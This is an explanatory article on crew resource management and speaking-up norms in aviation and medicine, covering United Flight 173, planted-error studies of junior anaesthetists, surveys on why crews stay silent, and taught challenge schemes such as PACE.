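# Crew resource management and speaking-up norms: teaching juniors to challenge and leaders to listen

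## What crew resource management is and where it came from

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in communication, leadership, monitoring and shared decisions for teams whose errors can kill people. Airlines began it around 1980, and the law now requires it for flight and cabin crew. Part of it teaches junior members to challenge a senior who seems to be making a mistake, and teaches leaders to ask for such challenges. United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978, killing ten people. That accident did more than any other to bring about CRM.

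### Flight 173

The aircraft was a four-engined DC-8 with 189 people on board, and it arrived over Portland on time, in good weather, with more than an hour's reserve of fuel. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the trouble started when the crew lowered the landing gear (*Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon*, 1979). They heard a thump, felt the aircraft yaw to the right, and got a green light for the nose wheel only. The wheels were down, but a corroded joint had let the right main gear fall freely, which disabled the switch for the cockpit light.

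At 17:12 the crew told the controllers about the problem and began to circle at 5,000 feet. They had about 13,300 pounds of fuel. With the gear down and the flaps partly out, the aircraft burned about 220 pounds a minute, so the fuel would last roughly an hour. The NTSB found no sign that anyone on board compared the fuel with the time remaining during the last half-hour of the flight.

The crew spent the first half-hour of circling on checks. The flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew, looked at the mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed that the main gear was locked. The captain called the company's maintenance base, reported 7,000 pounds of fuel, and agreed to land at about 18:05. He could have tried to land as soon as the call ended, but he had the flight attendants prepare the cabin for a possible crash landing and gave them no time limit, though the flight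 manual required one.

At 17:46 the first officer (the co-pilot) asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had, and he answered five thousand pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain the same question, got the same number, and repeated it. At 17:50 the captain asked for a landing-weight calculation that allowed for another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left at the end. The first officer said only, "Fifteen minutes?" The flight engineer said more plainly, "Not enough," and added that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here." The plan did not change, and about a minute later the captain told the flight engineer to tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. This was impossible, because holding until 18:05 would leave them less than half of that.

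The first officer asked about fuel again at 17:56 and was told that 4,000 pounds remained. The captain then sent the flight engineer, whose job included watching the fuel, to check on the cabin. He was away for four minutes. Around the time he returned, the aircraft was five nautical miles from the airport, and a controller told the crew to turn away again. The first officer accepted the instruction, and the captain did not object. The NTSB judged that the accident became inevitable at that point. When the flight engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", the captain replied with instructions about the fuel pumps in case the landing gear collapsed on touchdown.

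At 18:06, when the aircraft was 17 nautical miles out, the captain announced that they would go in to land. An engine was failing as he spoke. The first officer told him they were losing it. The captain asked why, twice, and the answer was "Fuel." Two minutes later the first officer told him to get the aircraft on the ground, which the NTSB counted as his first direct statement of a view. Even then the captain had a circuit breaker reset to see whether the landing gear lights would come on. The aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb about six nautical miles short of the airport at 18:15, killing the flight engineer and others.

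The investigators first blamed the captain, who had failed to watch the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. They also named a contributing cause, which was that the other two crew members had failed "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to get their concern across. They did not decide between the two, but if anything they leaned towards the first, reasoning that a crew who understood the position would have said something about the minutes left. The first officer's questions may simply have been requests for information, since the captain and the flight engineer had the fuel gauges in easy view.

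Later retellings tend to drop this doubt. For example, AVweb's *Close-Up* prints a note in the middle of the accident report stating that the first officer knew fuel was low and failed to say so convincingly. He certainly knew how many pounds of fuel were left, but the tape doesn't show whether he had worked out how many minutes it would last.

United's operations manual already told any crew member who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately, but the NTSB wanted training as well. Three of its four recommendations concerned the fuel gauges. In the fourth, it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to have airlines train their crews in "flightdeck resource management", which from the start included both participative management for captains and assertiveness for everyone else.

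### From correcting captains to managing error

In 1979 NASA held an industry workshop called Resource Management on the Flightdeck, where it presented its research into the causes of airline accidents. The research traced the human error in most crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes the workshop as the usual starting point for the history of crew resource management in the US. The workshop also produced the name, originally "cockpit resource management", and many of the airlines left planning to build courses.

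United launched the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. According to the trade magazine Professional Pilot, it was compulsory for all the airline's pilots and took nearly a full week. Other airlines had already begun some training of this kind. Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates USAir's programme to 1979, and KLM in the Netherlands was teaching human factors to its crews by the late 1970s.

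The psychologist Robert Helmreich had argued in a paper for the NASA workshop that personality and situation together determine how a crew responds. The early courses heavily emphasised personality. United's consultants came from corporate management training and modelled the course on the Managerial Grid, in which participants diagnose their own management style. The aim was to correct individuals, specifically autocratic captains and juniors who lacked assertiveness. According to Helmreich and colleagues, these courses gave general advice about dealing with people but did not clearly define good cockpit behaviour. Some exercises had nothing to do with flying, such as a popular game in which pilots ranked the supplies they would need if they were lost on the moon. Most pilots accepted the training, but some called it "charm school" or thought the company was trying to manipulate their personalities.

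Later courses gradually moved away from personality. In the mid-1980s they turned to the crew as a group, and the name changed from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management. Instructors now taught briefings, stress and how small errors build on one another, though pilots still complained of psychobabble. In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. Helmreich and colleagues think this was right but may have blurred the training's original purpose. From 1990 the FAA offered airlines more freedom in how they trained pilots if they built CRM into technical training, and some airlines added CRM behaviours to their checklists.

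By the late 1990s the same researchers were worried that crews no longer understood the purpose of CRM. When asked what it was, pilots typically answered that it was training to make people work together better, which is true but leaves out why that matters. The researchers proposed presenting CRM as error management. Error is inevitable, and a crew has three chances to deal with it: avoid it, trap it before it takes effect, or limit the damage. Suppose a pilot is about to type a wrong waypoint into the navigation computer. A careful briefing may prevent the mistake. If it doesn't, a colleague who checks the entry before the pilot executes it can trap it. If that fails too, a crew that keeps checking its position can still notice before the aircraft hits a hillside. An airline that wants crews to manage error this way has to stop punishing honest mistakes, though it can still punish wilful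 rule-breaking.

The change of framing matters a good deal for anyone who has to persuade seniors to accept correction. In the early courses, a first officer who spoke up was implicitly exposing a bad captain. Under error management, the first officer is catching a slip of the kind everyone makes, so the captain can accept the correction without admitting to a character flaw. When Helmreich and colleagues wrote, they had no data yet on whether crews accepted the new version more readily.

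Since the early 2000s, training has also covered threats from outside the crew, in addition to errors within it. In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) list six "generations" of CRM, but they doubt the boundaries were ever that clear and think it evolved slowly and piecemeal.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority gradient | The difference in status and power between a leader and the people who might correct the leader. It is steep when correction is hard. | The captain of Flight 173 had 27,638 flying hours, and his first officer had 5,209 and six months in that seat. |
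| Speaking up | Telling someone with the power to act about a concern, while there is still time to act on it. | A flight attendant who smells smoke rings the cockpit before take-off. |
| Challenge | Speaking up directly to the person whose decision or action is in doubt. | The flight engineer told the captain that fifteen more minutes would run them low on fuel. |
| Silence | Having a concern and not voicing it. | A nurse thinks the surgeon has the wrong knee and says nothing. |
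| Deference | Adopting a senior person's judgment in place of one's own, so that no concern may arise at all. | A co-pilot sees a low fuel figure, assumes that the captain has allowed for it, and stops thinking about it. |
| Psychological safety | The shared belief in a team that nobody will punish or ridicule a question, admission or objection. | A trainee asks a consultant to repeat a drug dose and doesn't brace for a sneer. |

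Silence and deference are easy to confuse because both sound like agreement to the captain. The NTSB noticed this danger. A captain who hears no objection from the first officer may take that as confirmation, so a first officer who stays quiet can reinforce an error.

Silence and deference need different remedies, though. A silent person already has a concern but is deterred by the possible consequences of voicing it. A set phrase to use, a leader who asks, and good reason to expect no reprisal can all help. These do little for a deferring person, who could answer "any concerns?" with a sincere no because they haven't formed a judgment independently of the senior's. Remedies for deference have to come earlier: asking juniors for their own estimate before the leader gives one, making a particular person responsible for a particular quantity, or fixing in advance a number at which the plan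 must change.

Flight 173 shows why one would want both. If the first officer was worried and hinting, he needed assertiveness training. If he had taken the captain's 18:05 landing as settled and was only keeping track of a number, he had nothing to assert, and a fixed deadline for starting the approach would have made the crew much safer. The NTSB seems to have allowed for either possibility. Besides the training, it wanted crews to set such a deadline and to divide up responsibilities while they dealt with a fault, since apparently nobody on Flight 173 had the specific task of watching the fuel. A third possibility is that someone simply doesn't notice the problem, in which case better monitoring would help more than the courage to speak up.

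### The captain still decides

CRM left rank in place. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, holds that the captain has final authority and final responsibility for the flight. CRM is meant to change the information the captain has when deciding. In *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), the FAA asks airlines to make it perfectly clear, in manuals and in every phase of training, that they encourage appropriate questioning between pilots and that it will bring no negative repercussions.

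"Flattening" the hierarchy, then, sensibly means making the gradient less steep. Flight 173 is a poor argument for going further. The NTSB found, among other things, that the captain failed to make timely, decisive decisions. He put off the order to land for most of an hour, rather than issuing orders his crew feared to question. Without a captain, the crew would have had the same problem with indecision, and perhaps a worse one.

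Much of CRM has nothing to do with hierarchy. The FAA's list also includes task allocation and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to come next. Pollitt and colleagues add workload management, fatigue and stress, and European regulators added resilience and the handling of startle and surprise to the syllabus in 2015. On Flight 173, three people fixed their attention on the landing gear, a failure of situation awareness, and the one best placed to watch the fuel was away in the cabin, a failure of workload management. A crew of equals could have made both mistakes. The FAA also warns that CRM cannot make up for a lack of technical skill.

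Medicine adopted the training in stages, starting with anaesthetists. Around 1990, David Gaba and colleagues at Stanford turned the cockpit courses into Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management, in which trainees handle emergencies on a mannequin in a mock operating room and then discuss how they worked together. Surgical teams followed with briefings before the first incision, checklists and courses for the whole operating-room staff, and the US government now offers hospitals a programme called TeamSTEPPS. The training suits medicine in some respects, because an operating room has an obvious captain and, as Helmreich and colleagues found, physicians share pilots' belief in their own invulnerability, the idea that a true professional decides as well in an emergency as on an ordinary day. It fits less well in that the surgeon and the anaesthetist come from separate professions, each with its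 own seniors, so a nurse with a concern may face two authority gradients at once.

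## Why juniors stay silent, and what time pressure adds

A junior who suspects that a senior is making a mistake has to decide quickly whether to say so. A simple formula helps to sort out the reasons for keeping quiet. The junior speaks when

**p × q × H > C + K**

where p is the chance that the concern is right, q is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, H is the harm avoided, C is the cost of the interruption, and K is the cost to the speaker, such as a sneer, a bad reference or a soured working relationship.

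Suppose a trainee anaesthetist suspects that the consultant has ordered the wrong drug. To take some invented numbers, let p be 0.2, q be 0.5 and H be 5,000, where one unit is a minute's delay in the operating room. The interruption counts as 5 units and the unpleasantness for the trainee as 200. The left side is then 500 and the right side is 205, so the trainee speaks up.

But the patient bears H, while the trainee bears K. If the trainee feels only a tenth of the harm, through guilt or a share of the blame, the left side drops to 50 and the trainee keeps quiet. The hospital is affected by the delay but not by the sneer, so it should want to hear any concern with more than a 0.2% chance of being right. A trainee who felt the harm in full would speak once that chance reached about 8%, and one who felt a tenth of it would wait until 82%.

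Pilots differ because they are on the aircraft. A first officer shares H with the captain, and so should speak up more readily once the danger is plain. The evidence partly fits this. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, examined the cockpit transcripts of 172 accidents and found that a crew member raised a hazard in all but two. But they counted any mention of a danger by anyone in the crew, including the captain, and "lot of birds here" was enough, so their result doesn't mean that juniors challenged their captains in 170 accidents.

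The formula describes silence but fits deference badly. A deferring junior treats the senior's decision as evidence that it is right, so p falls to almost nothing before the junior weighs anything up. Deferring is often reasonable, since a consultant who departs from the textbook usually has a reason. The formula also doesn't apply to someone who never noticed the problem, because they have no p to weigh.

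### When a senior errs on purpose

In a planted-error test, a senior deliberately makes a mistake during a simulation or drill to see who notices and who speaks up. St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012), in *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* ("Do residents and nurses voice safety-relevant concerns?"), ran one in a university anaesthesia department in Erlangen, Germany. On each of 18 training days, a senior anaesthetist worked through three simulated cases with juniors from the same department (41 residents and 18 nurses across all the days). Before the next case, the trainers secretly asked the senior to make seven mistakes.

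The patient in the story was a company board member on first-name terms with the head of the department, and he needed surgery for a suspected bowel obstruction. Four of the mistakes concerned equipment, and a junior could fix them silently, for instance by turning a valve. To correct the other three, the junior had to speak up. First, the senior left a stomach tube in place without emptying it. Then the senior ordered succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that can stop the heart of a patient with high potassium, although the chart showed a dangerously high level. Finally, when the patient's blood pressure collapsed and his heart raced, the senior ordered metoprolol, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure further. The seniors had instructions to ignore hints, but to thank anyone who objected clearly, correct the mistake and go on to the next one.

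The juniors noticed 66% of the problems they could solve only by speaking up, but said nothing about 72% of those. When they did speak, 35% of their remarks were hints, such as repeating the name of the drug as a question, and in another 25% they raised the problem once and dropped it. They clearly objected to just 11% of the problems they noticed, or about 7% of all the problems presented.

St.Pierre and colleagues also report that the patient received succinylcholine in 87.5% of cases and metoprolol in 98.3%. There were only 18 patients, so these must be percentages of participants, which means that about seven people clearly objected to succinylcholine and one to metoprolol. Even if all seven were on different teams, at least eleven of the 18 patients received succinylcholine and seventeen received metoprolol.

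Straight afterwards, the trainers asked the juniors why they had kept quiet:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Could give no reason | 37% |
| Found the order puzzling but let it go | 23% |
| Trusted the senior blindly | 12% |
| The senior had ordered it, which settled the matter | 12% |
| Seniors often ignore the standard procedures anyway | 8% |
| Did not feel responsible, given the patient's special status | 6% |
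| Did not know how to put it | 2% |

Fear of reprisal isn't on the list. The blind trusters were deferring, and the puzzled group came close to it, since they saw that the order clashed with what they knew but assumed that the senior knew better. Some participants didn't object even though they had seen a real patient need resuscitation after the same drug error. The most common excuse was that the senior would know what he or she was doing. The 8% who mentioned standard procedures had a more specific reason for a low p. If seniors skip the equipment check every day, skipping it today doesn't suggest a mistake.

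St.Pierre and colleagues think that liked and respected seniors may get the least help, because their teams have only seen them do well. If so, being approachable is not enough for a leader. It lowers K, but a junior who trusts the leader completely has no concern to raise.

These answers should be treated with some caution, because people don't always know why they stayed silent, as the 37% shows, and trust is a more flattering explanation than fear. The researchers themselves raise the possibility that some people claimed not to have noticed a problem because they were embarrassed at having let it pass. Juniors may also have some reason to fear speaking up. St.Pierre and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 25% of senior anaesthetists and 40% of senior surgeons, but only 2% of pilots, agreed that inexperienced team members should not question the decisions of experienced ones.

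Trainees did much better in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* (Beament and Mercer, 2016). Anaesthetists in their first or second year of training faced an unexpectedly difficult airway, and a consultant made a scripted error. The trainees challenged it effectively, and those with an extra year of experience did so faster and better. This may be partly because the trainees faced a single error in an obvious emergency, whereas the juniors in Erlangen had to pick out seven in what began as a routine procedure. The Erlangen juniors also worked for the seniors they had to challenge, and had just worked alongside them in three cases. These explanations are guesswork, because neither study varied these factors.

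Beament and Mercer also held focus groups with more experienced trainees, in their third to seventh years, who described 22 barriers. The researchers sorted these into worries about relationships, worries about the decision itself, and the balance of risks and benefits. Worries about relationships belong under K, and worries about the decision mostly under p.

In a third test, the junior had little reason to doubt the facts. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused blood under any circumstances, on religious grounds. Most of the trainee anaesthetists complied. When the researchers had set up the team without a hierarchy, most did not even question the order. However, a trainee might sincerely believe that saving the patient's life was right, and someone who agrees with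 an order isn't staying silent or deferring, so a plain slip, like the wrong drug, would be a better test of deference.

### Accident records and surveys

Accident records show how often crews fail to catch errors, but they are much worse at showing why. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including Flight 173, that the agency had blamed at least partly on the crew. It counted 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers were responsible for 54 of the 70. The uncaught mistake was a cause of the accident in 53 of the 70 cases and contributed to it in another 12.

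The NTSB could not determine whether the other crew member had missed the mistake or had seen it and kept quiet, so the figure of 31 out of 37 is not the share of accidents that silence caused. Any collection of crashes will also be full of uncaught mistakes, however good first officers usually are at catching them, because a caught mistake is much less likely to end in a crash.

Mistakes in tactical decisions, such as whether to abandon a landing, made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Procedural errors, such as a missed checklist item, made up 32% of the original errors but 16% of the unchallenged ones. This is roughly what the formula predicts. If the captain forgets to turn on a transponder, the first officer can be nearly certain of being right, and pointing it out offends nobody. Tactical decisions are matters of judgment, so the first officer is less sure,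 and the captain may hear an objection as a challenge to their authority.

Of the 28 tactical errors that nobody challenged, 20 were omissions, in which the captain failed to act. An omission doesn't signal when to speak, so the first officer can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act. Waiting raises p, because the mistake becomes more obvious, but lowers q, because less time is left to correct it. More than half of these first officers were also in their first year in the position, and in 11 of the 15 accidents with the relevant records, the two pilots had never flown together before that day.

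In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline, who reported staying silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up about a concern. HuffPost reported this as 48% of crew members having stayed silent at least once, which is a different and much milder claim.

The blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017) reproduces the breakdown by role. Captains reported speaking up 87% of the time, flight attendants 58%, first officers 31% and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, 28%. Weighted by group size, these average 52%, matching the overall figure. The reasons also varied widely, and most people gave more than one. The last column shows which term of the formula each reason mainly seems to affect.

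| Reason for silence | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% | K |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% | K |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% | K |
| Poor relationship with supervisor | 0% | 20% | 26% | 35% | K |
| Status differences | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% | K |
| Speaking seemed futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% | q |
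| Safety conflicted with efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% | C |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% | C |
| Bad effect on others | 24% | 24% | 16% | 36% | C |
| Inexperience in the job or aircraft | 14% | 13% | 3% | 0% | p |

These crew members stay silent for different reasons, so a single remedy would not suit them all. A promise of no reprisals addresses flight attendants' main worry, but it would do less for first officers, who worry more about getting on with the captain and whether the captain will take notice. Pursers mostly feel torn between safety and keeping the operation moving. Even captains hold back to avoid spoiling the mood in the cockpit or embarrassing the first officer, so rank can't be the whole explanation.

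Fear dominates these answers, whereas trust was prominent in Erlangen. Much of the difference probably comes from the method.

Bienefeld and Grote asked people to recall an occasion when they had kept a concern to themselves. Someone who never had a concern because they trusted the captain would have nothing to report. A survey of this kind therefore misses this kind of deference, while a planted-error test can detect both deference and silence.

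Surveys also depend on people's accounts of their own conduct. In *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses reports that 32% of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators said they speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful, compared with 10% in 2005. The increase may be real progress, or more people may now know what they ought to answer.

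### Finding out which cause is at work

For each mistake, the trainers in Erlangen asked each junior whether they had noticed it, whether they had thought it dangerous, what they had made of the senior's behaviour, and why they had said nothing. This is a good order to copy after a drill or a near miss, because there is no point asking someone why they didn't speak up about a mistake they hadn't noticed.

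| What the junior says afterwards | Likely cause | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't see it." | Not noticing | Give someone the task of watching that item |
| "I assumed she had a reason." | Deference, or a low p | Get the junior's own estimate first, and write down the standard |
| "He never changes his mind." | A low q | Change how the leader responds |
| "We were already late." | A high C | Agree in advance which concerns justify a delay |
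| "I have to work with him tomorrow." | A high K | Protect the speaker, and make challenges routine |

### Deadlines and stress

Urgency changes several terms of the formula at once. An interruption is more disruptive when seconds count, and there is less time for it to do any good, but the harm it could prevent may be larger and more imminent. We need experiments to find out whether juniors become quieter under pressure, because we can't work that out from the formula alone.

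*Group Members' Reactions to Opinion Deviates and Conformists* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1991) reports experiments on how groups treat dissenters. In one, groups of Israeli scouts discussed where to hold their annual work camp, and a member who was secretly helping the researchers argued against the popular choice. The scouts turned against the dissenter more when the disagreement came close to the deadline than when it came early. Background noise had a similar effect in later experiments. Kruglanski and Webster suggested that pressure makes people want a settled answer, and a dissenter keeps the question open. If so, a junior who waits to be sure before speaking will face a harsher reaction as the deadline approaches.

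In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, which covers individuals, groups and organisations. They argued that when an organisation is under threat, control tightens, influence moves towards the top, and the views of dominant members prevail more easily. They saw some sense in this, because it gives responsibility to the people closest to the organisation's values and goals. The thesis implies that in a small team under threat, juniors will defer more and leaders will listen less.

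Driskell and Salas (1991) tested both halves of that prediction in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, using 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each student saw his partner only on a screen, introduced as either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. For each pair of checkerboard patterns, the student chose the one he thought contained more white, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The patterns had no discernible right answer, and the researchers arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. For half of the experiment, the students were under stress because they expected tear gas to enter the room and believed that only their own score would count for the team.

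| Student's position | Kept his own answer, no stress | Kept his own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Junior to his partner | 57% | 41% |
| Senior to his partner | 73% | 60% |

Juniors and seniors both yielded more under stress, and by similar amounts. So the prediction was right about juniors but wrong about seniors, who became more willing to accept a subordinate's answer. Some other evidence also suggests that pressure can help. A study of group decisions, *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, describes an experiment by Kelly and Karau (1999) in which hurried groups were unexpectedly better at pooling facts that only some members knew.

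The thesis and the navy experiment agree about juniors but disagree about leaders. The experiment has an important limitation here, because the screen showed the partner's answer automatically and nobody had to speak up, interrupt or risk annoying anyone. It shows that a stressed senior may make more use of a junior's view once he has it, but it did not test whether the junior would have offered it. In a real cockpit, a captain could welcome help while the first officer has stopped offering any. Driskell and Salas mention an earlier simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

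The experiments also used different kinds of pressure, and a deadline, a loud noise and the threat of tear gas may not affect people the same way. The scouts were reacting to a fellow member rather than to a subordinate. All of the experiments applied pressure only briefly, so they provide little evidence about people who believe for months or years that time is running out, as some staff at AI companies do.

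### Does national culture explain crashes?

Some writers attribute silence mainly to national culture. The psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on power distance, the degree to which people accept that power is unequal. Malcolm Gladwell made the idea famous in *Outliers* (2008), which blamed Korean Air's bad safety record in the 1980s and 1990s largely on first officers who were too deferential to do more than hint. *Speaking Up?* repeats a claim that pilots from the highest-scoring countries were more than 2.5 times as likely to crash as those from the lowest-scoring ones.

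Crash rates compared between countries are weak evidence about what happens in cockpits, because countries with high scores also tend to be poorer and may have older aircraft, worse airports and weaker regulators. The blog *Ask a Korean!* objected in 2013 that Gladwell had fallen into "culturalism", the habit of explaining foreigners' behaviour by their culture. The 1997 Korean Air crash at Guam, one of Gladwell's main examples, does not fit the theory neatly. The first officer and the flight engineer did call for the captain to abandon the landing, though only seconds before impact, and the NTSB also blamed the captain's fatigue, inadequate training and a ground warning system that the FAA had restricted.

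The United States has a fairly low score, yet the NTSB found failures to monitor or challenge in 31 of 37 accidents at US airlines. Korea's later record also counts against the stronger versions of the theory. According to *Speaking Up?*, South Korean crash rates fell to the level of low-scoring countries after airlines changed their training, while the country's own score stayed high. A defender of the theory can reply that the training counteracted the culture, but that would mean an airline can overcome the culture's effect in a few years.

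The transcripts that Noort and colleagues collected are better evidence, because they show what crews actually said. At airlines from high-scoring countries, juniors raised hazards less often and captains raised them more often. When the score was 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds that a junior's remark would raise a hazard were about a third lower. The researchers found no clear sign that captains from high-scoring countries listened worse, though they had expected this. Listening improved over the years mainly at airlines from low-scoring countries, which may mean that the usual training works less well in high-scoring ones.

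So culture probably does make some difference to who speaks, though even this evidence has problems. All the flights ended in accidents, and the researchers didn't know the pilots' nationalities, so they used the score of the country where the airline was registered. A pilot may come from a different country. St.Pierre and colleagues describe the 2010 Air India Express crash at Mangalore, in which 158 people died after the captain, a Serbian flying for an Indian airline, ignored the first officer's timid objections. A national score would also be the same for every crew at an airline, so a manager couldn't use it to find out which captains the first officers are afraid to correct.

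## How to word a challenge and press it

Better wording alone won't do much to get juniors to speak up, since hardly any of those in the Erlangen simulation said they had kept quiet because they lacked the right words. Wording matters more once someone speaks, because a senior can easily miss or ignore a hint.

A full challenge has five parts, given here in the words of a surgical assistant who doubts the side of an operation:

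1. State the fact. "The consent form says right, but the mark is on the left."
2. State the worry. "I'm concerned that we're about to operate on the wrong side."
3. Propose an action. "I'd like us to look at the scan before we start."
4. Ask for an answer. "Can we do that now?"
5. If no good answer comes, say it again more forcefully, then take it to someone else.

Sydney HEMS (2017), an Australian helicopter ambulance service, teaches much the same sequence. It tells staff to focus the concern on the patient and base it on facts the other person can't dispute.

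### Hints in the cockpit

On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. A frozen sensor had given the crew a false reading of engine power. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer describes what the first officer said before the crash. He pointed out icicles, and the captain said "Yeah." He called de-icing a losing battle that gave a false sense of security. Then he proposed checking "those tops" again, since they had been waiting a while, and the captain said they would get to go in a minute. During the take-off run, the first officer said that the engine readings didn't seem right. The captain answered, "Yes, it is, there's 80," apparently meaning the airspeed. The first officer disagreed once more, then said "maybe it is".

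Fischer suggests that the first officer failed because he hinted. A listener may miss the real meaning of an indirect remark, or mistake politeness for indecision. That explains well why his remark about the icicles failed. It explains less well why his proposal to check failed, because there he did say what he wanted to do. But he didn't say what he was afraid of, and he dropped the matter after one brush-off.

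Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, measured softened speech in the transcripts of eight accidents, including this one and Flight 173. Their scale had four levels: harsher than direct ("Listen, close that damn window right now"), direct ("Close the window"), softened ("Would you close the window?") and highly softened ("Please, would you mind closing the window?"). Six airline crew members who rated a sample of remarks agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

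Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than their requests to subordinates. New topics that nobody took up had softer wording, on average, than those that others continued. Suggestions that captains didn't adopt also had softer wording, on average, than those they did, though the comparison included only 62 suggestions.

This doesn't prove that the softness was to blame. An unsure first officer speaks more tentatively and is probably wrong more often, so captains may have rejected some of these suggestions on their merits. Goguen and colleagues wanted simulator experiments to test whether crews perform better after training in direct speech. They found that people spoke more directly once the whole crew had recognised an emergency, so direct speech would at least be familiar to pilots in such training.

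### Which wording pilots use and which they prefer

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, asked 157 pilots at three US airlines to write down exactly what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake. First officers had to correct a captain, and captains had to correct a first officer. In one of the study's eight incidents, the pilot at the controls is flying towards a storm that shows on the radar 25 miles ahead. In a later study, 63 pilots rated how effective each wording would be if a pilot of the other rank said it to them.

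| Form | Example | Use and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Captains' usual choice. Both ranks rated it below crew obligation, even at high risk. |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Captains rarely used it, and first officers did so mainly at high risk. Both ranks rated it highly. |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | One of the three forms that first officers most liked to hear from captains. |
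| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | First officers rated it below crew obligation. |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Both ranks rated it highly. |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | First officers' usual choice. Captains rated it above commands. |

Both captains and first officers became more direct as the risk rose. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. Among first officers, the three most direct forms together rose from 24% to 47%, but hints were still the most common single form. When the risk was high, which is when a missed hint can do the most damage, first officers hinted more if the captain's mistake was embarrassing.

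Fischer and Orasanu repeated the exercise with 376 pilots from three European countries and found a smaller gap between the ranks than in the US. They had expected a larger gap because earlier attitude surveys had suggested that American cockpits were less hierarchical. They also tested about thirty American women and found that rank affected their directness in the same way as it affected men's.

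Captains rated hints highly even though softened suggestions tend to fail, partly because Fischer and Orasanu counted any statement of a problem as a hint if it left out the action. "Clearance was to 9000!" is a hint on their scale, but it isn't soft. The instructions also favoured tact, because they defined the most effective wording partly as wording that kept a good atmosphere. And the raters had just read a description of the mistake they were supposed to have made. A captain absorbed in a landing-gear light doesn't have that advantage, so I expect hints to do worse in the air than on paper.

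The best opening is probably a statement of crew obligation with a reason, such as "There are storm cells on the radar. I think we need to turn left now." Pilots rated remarks with a reason higher than those without, and found them just as direct. A reason also lets the other pilot check whether the speaker is right. Fischer points out that the study didn't show what first officers would do if the captain took no notice of their first remark, and suggests that training should cover the follow-up.

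### Four taught schemes

*Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990), by a retired American Airlines captain and psychologist, discusses captains whose performance slowly deteriorates through fatigue, illness or drugs. Besco argued that copilots need a well-rehearsed series of steps for responding, because they can't be expected to improvise. When a captain says "I've got it" to take the controls, everyone understands, but copilots had no accepted equivalent.

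PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) is a series of increasingly forceful ways to challenge someone. Its origin is unclear. Sydney HEMS credits the military, while Aviation Week's *P.A.C.I.N.G The Captain* discusses Besco's work on the copilot's "Catch-22", in which ignoring a captain's mistake and responding to it both lead to trouble. RCEMLearning's *Communication PACE*, a British teaching page for emergency doctors, gives the example of a patient whose oxygen level falls during an endoscopy. The nurse asks whether the doctor is happy with a reading of 85% (probe), then says that it is falling and should be higher (alert), then tells the doctor to stop (challenge). The doctor puts her off each time, so she takes the endoscope out herself and starts ventilating the patient (emergency).

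Other versions of PACE end differently. In Sydney HEMS's version, the last step is a warning of immediate danger, and in Patient Safety Learning's *RCOG* version, the E stands for "escalate". A hospital that adopts PACE therefore has to tell its staff whether they may warn, fetch someone or act at the last step.

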